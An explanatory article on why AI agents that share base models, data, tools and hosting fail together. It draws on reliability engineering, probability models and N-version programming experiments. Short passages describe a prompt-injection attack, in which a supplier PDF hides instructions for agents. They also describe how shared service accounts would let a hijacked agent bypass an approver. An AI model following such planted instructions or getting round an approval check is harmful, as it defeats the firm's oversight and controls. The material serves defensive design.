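# Why AI agents that share models, tools and hosting fail together, and what that costs decentralised organisations

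## What decentralised groups of agents are meant to gain, and what they share

Correlated failure means that several components fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Engineers have studied it for decades in reactors, cars and computer networks, wherever a design relies on a spare part or a second check. The same problem now arises in groups of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work on a task. It usually consists of a language model, instructions, and software that connects the model to files, programs and other agents. The trained model is called the agent's base model, and many agents can run on the same one.

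In a decentralised multi-agent organisation, no single agent decides everything, and parts of the group can act, check or refuse separately. Firms build such groups partly for convenience and partly for safety, so that a single fault, bad judgement or break-in does little damage. Whether the damage stays small depends on how independently the agents fail. Failures are independent when learning that one agent has failed does not change the chance that another has.

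A firm that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might use three AI agents to handle its purchase contracts. A writer agent drafts each contract. A reviewer agent checks the draft against the firm's purchasing rules and returns it with corrections. An approver agent, which takes no orders from the other two, decides whether to sign. The three agents are separate parties on the organisation chart, but they run on the same base model, read from the same document store, call the same library of tools (for converting currencies, looking up suppliers and filing contracts), and are hosted in one region of one cloud provider.

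### Five expected benefits

The most obvious benefit is containing errors. If the writing agent puts the wrong delivery date into a draft, only that draft is affected. Engineers use the term "failure domain" for everything that stops working or goes wrong when a particular part of a system fails. Splitting work among agents should keep failure domains small.

The reviewer adds independent checking, a form of redundancy. Redundancy means having several components do or check the same job so that the failure of one does not matter. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that vote on a decision to ensemble methods in machine learning, where combining several models' outputs corrects the errors of any one. A reviewer is worth adding only where its errors differ from the writer's.

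Containing break-ins differs from containing accidental failures because an attacker looks for the weak point. Suppose a supplier sends a PDF with hidden instructions for any AI system that reads it. If the writer follows them, the attacker should gain only the writer's permissions. Google's guidance on resilient systems calls this compartmentalisation, which means dividing a system into small operational units with limited access into and out of each. The same barriers can contain both attacks and accidental failures. Here, "firewall" means any such separation, not only the network device. Examples include a separate password for the approver and a separate document store.

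Groups of agents are also meant to search more widely and use local knowledge. Reid and colleagues describe a "collaborative swarm", whose members bring different perspectives, capabilities or strategies to one problem. They also describe a looser arrangement in which human resources, finance and IT each run their own agent. In the purchasing firm, the writer might work from the correspondence with a supplier while the reviewer works from legal precedents, so each would notice things missing from the other's material.

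The approver adds a separate power to refuse. It can block an action, whereas a reviewer only gives an opinion, which someone can overrule or ignore. Even an approver with mediocre judgement has some value, because a faulty or hijacked writer cannot complete a purchase without its approval.

### Four shared layers

Agents built on the same base model share its errors of judgement. Suppose the model tends to read "thirty days from the end of the month" as thirty days from the date of the invoice. The writer drafts the payment clause on that reading, the reviewer finds it correct, and the approver signs it. Giving the agents different job titles and instructions does not correct the misreading. In a similar hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because all five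 agree.

A monoculture is a population in which most members rely on the same model, software or supplier. Sharing a model mainly weakens independent checking. If three agents always err together, they give the firm no more information than one, and the effective number of independent agents measures this loss. Sharing a model also makes search less varied, because the agents tend towards the same ideas. It makes break-ins harder to contain too, since a hidden instruction that works on the writer may also work on the reviewer if the draft contains it.

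Reid and colleagues describe agents sharing a single base model as the status quo. Making agents differ takes resources, and a standard model is easier to maintain and predict. They add that buying models from several vendors removes only part of the problem, because different models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar optimisation methods.

Data and context form another shared layer. Context is the material that a model receives for a task, such as retrieved documents, earlier messages and summaries of past work. These records can be stale, false or planted. If the document store still holds last year's purchasing rules, with an approval limit of €50,000 instead of the current €20,000, all three agents can reason perfectly and still let through a contract that the firm has forbidden. Replacing the reviewer with another company's model would not help, because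 the new reviewer would look up the same rule. Shared data therefore weakens independent checking even when the agents use different models. It also exposes every agent to the same bad record, and agents that read only a common store have no local knowledge.

Google recommends that each failure domain keep its own copy of the data. Because these copies can reproduce errors in the original, Google also validates incoming updates and keeps older versions for a time in case the newest turns out to be corrupt.

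Shared tools can spread both errors and break-ins. A broken currency converter gives the same wrong figure to every agent that calls it, which defeats error containment and much of the checking. Break-ins spread most easily through tools because tools carry permissions. Google's guidance explains how this happens using service accounts, the identities programs use to log in to other programs. An attacker who takes over one job can impersonate its account across the network and reach whatever the other jobs under that account can reach. Google therefore advises running different jobs under different accounts, even when one team writes and operates them all.

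In the purchasing firm, the tool library might log in to the contract system under one account for all three agents. An attacker who controlled the writer could then sign contracts without deceiving the approver, because the approver's power to refuse would exist only in its instructions and the system's permissions would not enforce it.

Hosting means the machines, network and cloud services that the agents run on, including the service that answers calls to the base model. Its typical fault is an outage. Outages of shared hosting, including those of 3 September 2026, can affect organisations that have no dealings with one another. *Beyond Downtime*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a Google outage during which Cloudflare and OpenAI reported problems with services that depended on the affected components. In the purchasing firm, a regional outage stops the writer, the reviewer and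 the approver at once, so none of them can take over another's work. Shared hosting can also spread break-ins. Two customers' virtual machines on the same hardware rely on the same software to keep them apart, so an unknown flaw in that software exposes both.

When an outage takes down an agent that has the power to refuse decisions, a default chosen earlier determines whether those decisions go through without it. Google distinguishes systems that fail open, which keep serving when a safeguard is missing, from systems that fail closed, which lock down. If a list of access permissions fails to load, a system that fails open lets everyone in and a system that fails closed lets no one in. Suppose the purchasing firm sends out any contract that the approver has not rejected within an hour. When the approver goes down, every contract goes out. If the firm instead requires the approver's signature,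 purchasing halts until the region recovers, which is expensive, but no contract goes out unapproved.

### Common causes and cascades

Agents can fail together in two ways that look alike from outside. One shared cause can make several components fail without any of them affecting another, or a failure can pass from one component to the next through their connections. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars, calls the first kind a common-cause failure and the second a cascading failure. It defines a common-cause failure as two or more elements failing "directly from a single specific event or root cause".

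Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascade more narrowly, as a failure that grows over time through positive feedback. One server fails from overload, the others take on its traffic, and the extra load makes another fail. Failures can also cascade through a chain of agents without such feedback. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and turns 10,500 units into 105,000. A procurement agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks, all of which would be sensible if the forecast were right.

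A limit on order size, or a plausibility check when one agent passes the forecast to another, would stop the manufacturer's cascade. Neither would have helped the five fraud detectors. They could miss the same scheme without ever exchanging a message, because each had the same fault from the start. Cutting connections contains cascades, but the firm has to vary or repair what the agents share to address a common cause.

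Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish monoculture from conformity. Monoculture comes from how the system was specified, while conformity develops as agents work and begin to accept and repeat one another's claims. Conformity spreads through connections between agents, so it belongs with cascades. Showing the reviewer the contract without the writer's confident covering note may reduce it.

Real incidents often combine cascades and common-cause failures. ISO notes that a cascade can itself be the root of a common-cause failure. Communications of the ACM calls the Google outage a cascading failure, which accurately describes how it spread from one foundational service to the services built on it. For a firm with three agents on the affected cloud, the same outage is a common cause. Both kinds of failure also occur inside the purchasing firm. The writer starts a cascade by passing its misread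 payment clause to the reviewer, and the reviewer misses the error because it shares the writer's base model.

### Wrong agents and unavailable agents

Much of the traditional work on reliable computer networks deals with machines that stop, lose messages or lose contact with one another. He and Yu (2026), in *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, point out that an agent can be online, authorised and busy, and still reach a wrong conclusion. He and Yu call it "correlated reasoning failure" when several agents make the same false inference. In their example, three monitoring agents from one model family all mistake a temporary network timeout for broken hardware and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup machines.

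He and Yu somewhat overstate the gap. The classical theory does include Byzantine faults, in which a component may do anything, including give a wrong answer. But the usual guarantees against such faults hold only while the faulty members remain below a fixed share of the group, and a flaw in a common base model can make more members than that faulty at once.

An unavailable agent is comparatively easy to notice and replace. The replacement can be an exact copy, with the same base model and instructions, as long as it runs somewhere else. If an agent is making an error, a copy would repeat it, so the firm needs a different model, a different source of data, or a person. However, a reviewer agent that uses another company's model won't help in an outage if both models run in the same cloud region.

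Errors are also harder to detect when agents make the same ones, especially if the firm relies on comparing their outputs. ISO describes a car with two temperature sensors and a rule that treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction by similar amounts, the difference stays below 5 °C and the rule detects no fault. ISO calls this a common mode failure, a common-cause failure in which the components fail in the same manner. Similarly, if a writer agent and a reviewer agent misread a clause in the same way, comparing their readings won't reveal the error.

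### Where the concern comes from

Reliability engineering is the oldest source on common-cause failures. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, now defines these as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US nuclear regulator, traces the subject to a reactor safety study of October 1975, after which risk analysts recognised that dependent failures could defeat the redundancy designed into a plant. The 1975 study listed the possible sources of such failures as a common property, process, environment or external event. Two decades later, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reported that common-cause failures had occurred in virtually all complex systems that use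 redundancy, and that the term still had no standard definition.

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration that began in 1994 because common-cause failures are too rare for most countries to study alone. The project separates complete failures, in which every redundant component fails, from partial ones, in which at least two fail but not all. Groups of agents need the same distinction, since a shared model may cause two out of three reviewers to err.

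In nuclear safety, NRC distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the condition that exposes several components to that cause. The distinction also applies to agents. If three agents run on a model that misreads a phrase, the misreading is the root cause and their use of the same model is the coupling factor. A shared cause can produce different symptoms. In NRC's example, poor control of procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch and could leave its twin with badly installed packing, so finding the twin's switch correctly set would be little evidence that the twin was unaffected. Likewise, an outdated rulebook might lead the writer to insert a bad clause and the reviewer to overlook a missing one, and someone comparing the two errors would not at first suspect a single source.

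The idea of software monoculture comes from computer security, which borrowed the word from farming, where one disease can ruin a field sown with a single variety. In the early 2000s, security specialists argued over whether the dominance of one desktop operating system had created the same risk. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can exploit the same flaw on every machine that runs the software. The counterargument was that maintaining and patching many different systems is expensive, and firms now put all their agents on one model for much the same reason.

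In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied the concern to agents under the heading "homogeneity and correlated failures". They argue that the most advanced foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, are so expensive to train that only well-resourced developers can build them. There are therefore few such models, and many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones. A handful of models would then be connected to a disproportionate number of agents, which would inherit the same failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Overlapping training data could strengthen the effect, as could training models on text produced by other models. They add that shared tools and dependencies in AI development also make what the literature calls algorithmic monoculture more likely.

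They do not treat the outcome as inevitable and note that designers might make groups of agents more robust than single ones. They base their case for homogeneity on the structure of the industry. They identify how agents could come to fail together, but not how often they do. That depends on how much of each agent's error comes from the shared layers and how much is its own.

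## What probability theory says about agents that fail together

A small probability model can show how much harm a given amount of sharing does. Suppose each agent in a group fails on a task with probability p. On a fraction ρ (rho) of tasks, either all the agents fail, with probability p, or they all succeed. On the remaining tasks, they fail independently of one another. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, call this the common-shock law and apply it to parallel calls to one base model. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same construction for agents' votes, but acknowledge that dependence in real systems may be too complex for one number to describe.

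Each agent still fails with probability p overall, so testing agents one at a time cannot reveal ρ, but testing them in pairs can. The probability that two agents both fail is ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is ρp(1 − p) higher than p², the probability if they failed independently. Dividing that excess by p(1 − p), the variance of one agent's outcome, gives ρ, so ρ is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between two agents' failures. It ranges from 0, when agents fail independently, to 1, when they all fail or all succeed together.

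If three agents each fail on 10% of tasks independently, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of tasks. In the common-shock model with ρ = 0.4, the 40% of tasks with a shared fate contribute 0.4 × 10% = 4% and the other 60% contribute 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.06%, so all three agents fail on 4.06% of tasks. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Outcome for three agents | Independent | ρ = 0.4 |
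|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 4.06% |
| At least two fail, so a majority vote is wrong | 2.8% | 5.68% |
| All three succeed | 72.9% | 79.7% |

The last row matters for a chain, where a task succeeds only if every agent does its part. Correlation helps a chain because failures that would have spoiled three different tasks now spoil only one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that for two agents, the covariance of their failures adds the same amount to the chance that both succeed and to the chance that both fail. Multiplying the agents' individual probabilities as if they were independent therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a backup.

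Shared causes of failure make redundancy and checking less effective. Suppose the purchasing firm's writer makes an error in 10% of contracts and its reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the two are independent, 1% of contracts go out with an uncaught error. Now suppose 40% of the writer's errors come from a cause the reviewer shares, such as the same misreading of a payment clause. If the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 4.6% of contracts go out with an uncaught error. Anchan and Sen describe this as a drop in the reviewer's effective recall, the share of errors it catches, here from 90% to 54%. The reviewer is no less able than before, and it might still catch 90% of errors planted by a human in a test.

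### How many independent agents a group is worth

Suppose several agents estimate the price of a shipment and the firm averages their answers. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Asking how many independent agents would give the same variance leads to the effective number:

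n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes this formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for sampling people who resemble one another. At ρ = 0.4, three agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, ten to 2.2, and a hundred to 2.46. n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, however large the group grows.

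Voting has a similar ceiling. The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument for deciding by majority. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of error falls towards zero at least exponentially with the number of jurors.

In the common-shock model, the error shrinks towards ρp instead. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.4, a vote of three agents is wrong 5.68% of the time, a vote of five 4.51%, and a vote of eleven 4.02%. Adding more agents never brings the error below 4%, because on 4% of tasks they are all wrong together. Even a judge that always recognised a correct answer could not get below 4%, since on those tasks no agent gives one.

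The effective number of agents, n_eff, can overstate how reliable a majority vote is. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, a very large group has an n_eff close to 10, yet its majority is wrong at least 0.5% of the time. A majority of five independent agents would be wrong only 0.116% of the time. The discrepancy arises because the formula for n_eff matches the variance of an average, not the chance that most of the group errs at once.

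Fortuna and Bertalanič tested these limits on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents running on the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one agent answered 34.3% of the problems correctly, and at least one of 30 agents was correct on 54.4%. Voting closed almost none of this gap. As more samples from one model are added, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, so a larger vote helps only where that answer is correct. On rough numerical estimates, such as order-of-magnitude questions about physics and geography, averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because errors shared across a model's samples made up about 87% of the squared error.

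The models were small, and the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which lowers scores on arithmetic. Strong current models would score far higher. But the argument about the most frequent answer is mathematical, so it holds for any model whose answers a firm samples repeatedly and puts to a vote.

A majority vote discards a correct answer that only a minority of agents gives. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model compare the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged. On GSM8K, this recovered the correct answer in 65% of the cases where a correct minority had been outvoted. Examining the agents' reasoning can therefore recover correct answers that a vote would lose, but not on tasks where every agent is wrong.

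The floor also affects whether a budget is better spent on more agents or on one agent that thinks longer. Anchan and Sen prove that with a large enough budget, many agents are more accurate if their shared-failure floor is below the error rate that one agent still has after unlimited thinking. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time at the normal budget and 3% of the time however long it thinks. Under the common-shock model, a large enough budget makes voting more accurate than the single agent only if ρ is below 0.3.

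### A claim that correlation hardly matters

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. It describes a system that splits work into small actions, has several agents perform each one, and takes a vote. The target, taken from manufacturing, is at most 3.4 defects per million actions. According to the paper, eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

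Their own common-shock formula for correlated agents gives a different answer. Under it, the vote fails with probability at most (1 − ρ)P + ρp, where P is the failure probability for a vote of independent agents. At ρ = 0.99 and p = 5%, the second term alone is 4.95%, or 49,500 defects per million. Eleven agents that nearly always succeed or fail together are about as reliable as one agent.

The mistake is in the algebra, since setting the formula equal to the target T and solving for ρ gives (T − P)/(p − P). Patel and colleagues print (p − T)/(p − P), which is one minus the right answer. With eleven agents, P is 5.8 per million, so they miss the target even at zero correlation. Another theorem in the same paper correctly puts the minimum at thirteen agents. With thirteen, the largest correlation that meets the target is about 0.00005, and adding more agents could never raise that limit above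 0.00007.

Patel and colleagues report far larger correlations: 0.42 for runs of one model, 0.18 after varying temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and 0.08 across model families. They describe the last figure as "well below tolerance thresholds". At that correlation, their formula gives about 4,000 defects per million.

The system could do better than that in practice, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes when wrong answers differ from one another, and the formula does not account for this. Patel and colleagues also report 3.4 defects per million across three business uses. Confirming such a rate with 99% confidence requires about 1.35 million actions in a row without a defect. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error all the agents share, which is the case a high correlation describes.

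### The same average, with far worse bad days

Correlation changes the spread of the number of failures but not the average. If 100 agents each fail on 5% of days, an average of five fail per day, whatever they have in common. The variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents, p is each agent's probability of failing and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. If these 100 agents are independent, the variance is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 2.2. At ρ = 0.3, the variance is 30.7 times as large and the standard deviation is 12.1.

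In the common-shock model with ρ = 0.3, all 100 agents fail together on 1.5% of days, or five to six days a year. If the agents failed independently, even twenty would fail on the same day about once in ten million days.

Correlation also makes days when every agent works more common, raising their share from 0.6% to 29%. A short trial is therefore misleading, because a firm that watched the correlated group for thirty days would see many more of these perfect days than with independent agents, and would have a 64% chance of never seeing the group collapse.

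Whether the spread matters depends on how losses add up. A firm that loses €1,000 for each failed agent, and can absorb any total, expects to lose €5,000 a day whether or not failures cluster. Clustering may even save money if the main expense is a flat fee for calling out an engineer. It does harm when recovery capacity is limited. Staff who can take over the work of twenty agents can cope with independent failures almost every day, but several times a year the correlated group leaves them with the work of a hundred. Similarly, a supplier of temporary staff that can serve five firms in difficulty may have nobody to send when all hundred of its customers call on the same morning.

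### Why programs written separately still fail together

The common-shock model assumes a shared cause but does not specify its source. One such cause can operate even when the components have no contact with each other. In the 1980s, designers of critical systems such as flight controls considered having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, showed why they would not, even if the teams never communicated.

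They gave every input x a number θ(x), the proportion of all the programs teams might write for the job that would fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function. On any particular input, two programs written separately do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that may arrive. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance:

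chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure chance of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a failure chance of 0.5. A program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.35% of inputs. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.51%, about seven times as much.

This happens because one program's failure is evidence about the input. When the first program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input was hard. The second program's chance of failing on the same input therefore rises from 5.9% to 42.5%, even though neither program has affected the other.

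Programs would fail independently only if every input that occurs were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also warned against taking a low failure rate as a sign of independence, since independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. The relative error from assuming independence can be worst for reliable programs, which fail on almost nothing except a few hard inputs. In a worked example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. The independence formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of 110.

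A designer can need many more versions when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on two inputs in ten thousand. They had no measurements of how difficulty varies, so they assumed a hypothetical but plausible-looking spread. They needed seventeen versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, while the independence formula gave five. The following year, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained some measurements in an experiment and decisively rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

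Adding versions can also raise the failure rate. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three programs picked at random is wrong on it 64.8% of the time, and the chance of error approaches certainty as more programs vote. This follows from the jury theorem, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose with every version added after that.

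The theory also applies to agents that run on one base model. Repeated runs of the model on the same question are independent draws, just as separately written programs are, but some questions are harder for that model than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that the correlation between two runs is therefore the variance of the difficulty divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. For the easy and hard inputs above, this gives ρ = 0.39, so agents that never communicate can still have a correlation close to the 0.4 used earlier.

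### Methods that find different inputs hard

Difficulty is relative to whoever is doing the work. A contract with an unusual date format may defeat one model and give another no trouble. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs produced by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance:

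chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the next table, each method still fails on 5.9% of inputs, and a tenth of all inputs are hard for it. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs changes.

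| Hard inputs of methods A and B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.51% | 7.2 times |
| Half in common | 1.31% | 3.8 times |
| Unrelated, so that a tenth coincide by chance | 0.35% | the same |
| None in common | 0.11% | 0.3 times |

Both methods are equally reliable in every row, so a firm cannot tell from their average scores alone which row applies to it. A reviewer agent with a slightly worse average than the alternatives may still be the best choice if it makes mistakes in different places from the writer.

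Failures can coincide less often than they would if they were independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on reactor-protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Researchers switched individual faults on and off, counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together, and divided by the rate expected under independence. Some ratios were far above one and others far below. The low ratios arose because one program's fault could only produce a false 1 and the other program's only a false 0, so both could never be wrong at once. The experiment examined pairs of single faults in early versions, so it provides little evidence about how often finished programs fail together.

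The same experiment also found a less obvious source of positive correlation. The same conditions can trigger two unrelated faults. Suppose the writer and the reviewer have different bugs in how they handle foreign currency, and each bug causes an error in 20% of foreign contracts. If a tenth of all contracts are foreign, each agent errs on 2% of contracts. Both would err on 0.04% of contracts if their errors were independent. The true figure is 0.4%, ten times higher, because both bugs affect only foreign contracts. Giving the agents different faults therefore does not make their errors independent if the same contracts trigger those faults.

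Littlewood and colleagues thought designers would rarely be able to estimate θ, because doing so would take a great many separately written programs. This obstacle is smaller for agents, because running a model again costs little. Fortuna and Bertalanič generated about 68 million answers for their study. It is still difficult to find test questions that resemble the firm's real work and have known answers.

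### The limit set by a shared host

A group of agents on one host cannot be available more often than the host is. Suppose any of three agents can do a job, and each is up 95% of the time while its host is running, independently of the others. If the host never failed, at least one agent would be up 1 − 0.05³ = 99.99% of the time. If all three run on one host that is up 99.9% of the time, the figure falls to 0.999 × 0.999875 = 99.89%, which leaves about 9.9 hours a year with no agent available.

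Adding agents to that host barely reduces downtime. Even ten agents would all be unavailable at once for almost 8.8 hours a year, because the host itself is down for that long. Three agents on three separate hosts of the same quality would all be down for only 1.2 hours a year, provided that the hosts fail independently. The downtime would be longer if the hosts shared a region, a network or a login service, or if all three agents called one model provider. Each shared service limits how often the group can be available. If all the agents depend on two services that are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the group is available at most 99.8% of the time.

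If all three agents have to be up, as when a purchase needs a writer, a reviewer and an approver, sharing a host is slightly better. All three are up 85.7% of the time on one host and 85.5% on three, because with three hosts it is more likely that at least one is down. A firm that measured only how often purchases went through would see no problem with the shared host.

### What one correlation number leaves open

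In the hosting example, the shared host makes it 8.5 times as likely that all three agents are down at once, even though the correlation between any two agents' downtime is only about 0.02 and the effective number of agents is 2.9 out of a possible 3. When joint failures would otherwise be very rare, a small correlation can account for nearly all of them.

The same correlation can also describe very different risks. In the common-shock model, 100 agents with an average of five failures a day and ρ = 0.3 all fail together on 1.5% of days. A different cause, perhaps a recurring fault in a data feed, could make each agent fail with probability 33.5%, independently of the others, on about 15% of days, and leave no failures on the rest. The average, the correlation and the standard deviation would be the same, but about a third of the agents would fail on the worst days, and all of them would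 practically never fail at once. A firm would prepare quite differently for these two situations, but it could not tell from measurements of pairs which one it faced. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a related reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

Votes can be just as hard to predict. In the example with easy and hard inputs, a tenth of the inputs are hard and each agent fails on half of those, so a very large vote is wrong on 5% of all inputs. If the failure chance on hard inputs were 49% instead of 50%, a large enough vote would get almost all of them right. At 51%, it would get almost all of them wrong, for an overall error rate of about 10%, even though the average failure rate and the correlation would hardly change.

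Anchan and Sen put a bound on this uncertainty by assuming that each task has a hidden failure rate and that the agents fail independently given that rate. The error of a very large vote then lies between zero and ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²). This upper limit is 10% in the example. The bound is more useful when the correlation is low. For agents that fail 5.5% of the time with ρ = 0.12, they calculate that the error of such a vote is 0.7% under the common-shock model and at most 3.1% under any model that meets their assumptions.

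It is also possible to assume nothing at all about dependence. In a chain, the chance that at least one agent fails cannot exceed the sum of the agents' separate chances of failing. If Σs is the sum of the success probabilities of m agents, the chance that all of them succeed is therefore at least

max(0, Σs − (m − 1))

The probability that all the agents succeed is also at most the success probability of the weakest agent. For three agents that each succeed 90% of the time, these limits are 70% and 90%, and both of the earlier answers, 72.9% and 79.7%, lie between them. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower limit is zero. Their failure probabilities add up to 100%, so a different agent could fail on each task and leave none on which all four succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average success rate of m agents is no higher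 than 1 − 1/m.

The corresponding limit for backups is that the agents cannot all fail together more often than the best of them fails. Three agents that each fail on 10% of tasks might all fail together on anything from 0% to 10% of tasks. A majority vote, however, can be wrong more often than its best member. If the three agents erred only in pairs, and each pair was wrong on a different 5% of tasks, each agent would still fail on 10% of tasks, but the vote would be wrong on 15%.

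Filling the gap with a standard statistical model of dependence can give the wrong answer, as an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues shows. Three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. A widely used model fitted to those figures gives a 39% chance that all three succeed, but the figures are consistent with anything from 33% to 46.5%. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the margin of error around 39%, even if the true figure is 33%.

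The alternative is to measure more than pairs and calculate the worst case among all the patterns of success and failure that fit the measurements. On data from a four-agent chain, the success rates of single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the success rates for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%. The group rates cannot be calculated from each agent's own score, so somebody has to run the agents on the same tasks and count how often they succeed together.

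## Controlled experiments on redundant programs and paired agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large count of joint failures. In the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently, an assumption of N-version programming, in which such programs vote. Engineers already relied on paired programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg.

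### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The students wrote part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For one condition, for example, it checks whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. They had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests.

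Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 intermediate and final results with those of a reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine on 936. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain the overlap.

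About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot the angle of 180 degrees. One of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when precision is limited. This made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

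Voting still removed about 95% of failures. The average program failed on 702 inputs per million, and the published counts imply that the average vote of three programs failed on about 37. If failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed on only about one input per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

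### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Avizienis had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

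Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous version of his method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson defended the quality of their programs, which had an average failure rate of 0.07%. The programs in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson allowed that those inputs might have been chosen for difficulty. The UCLA experiments had also used students. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but that participant's program still failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student who had none.

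The critics also thought 200 tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests served only to select programs for the experiment. More testing might not have helped much. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson later found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause correlated failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases that programmers do.

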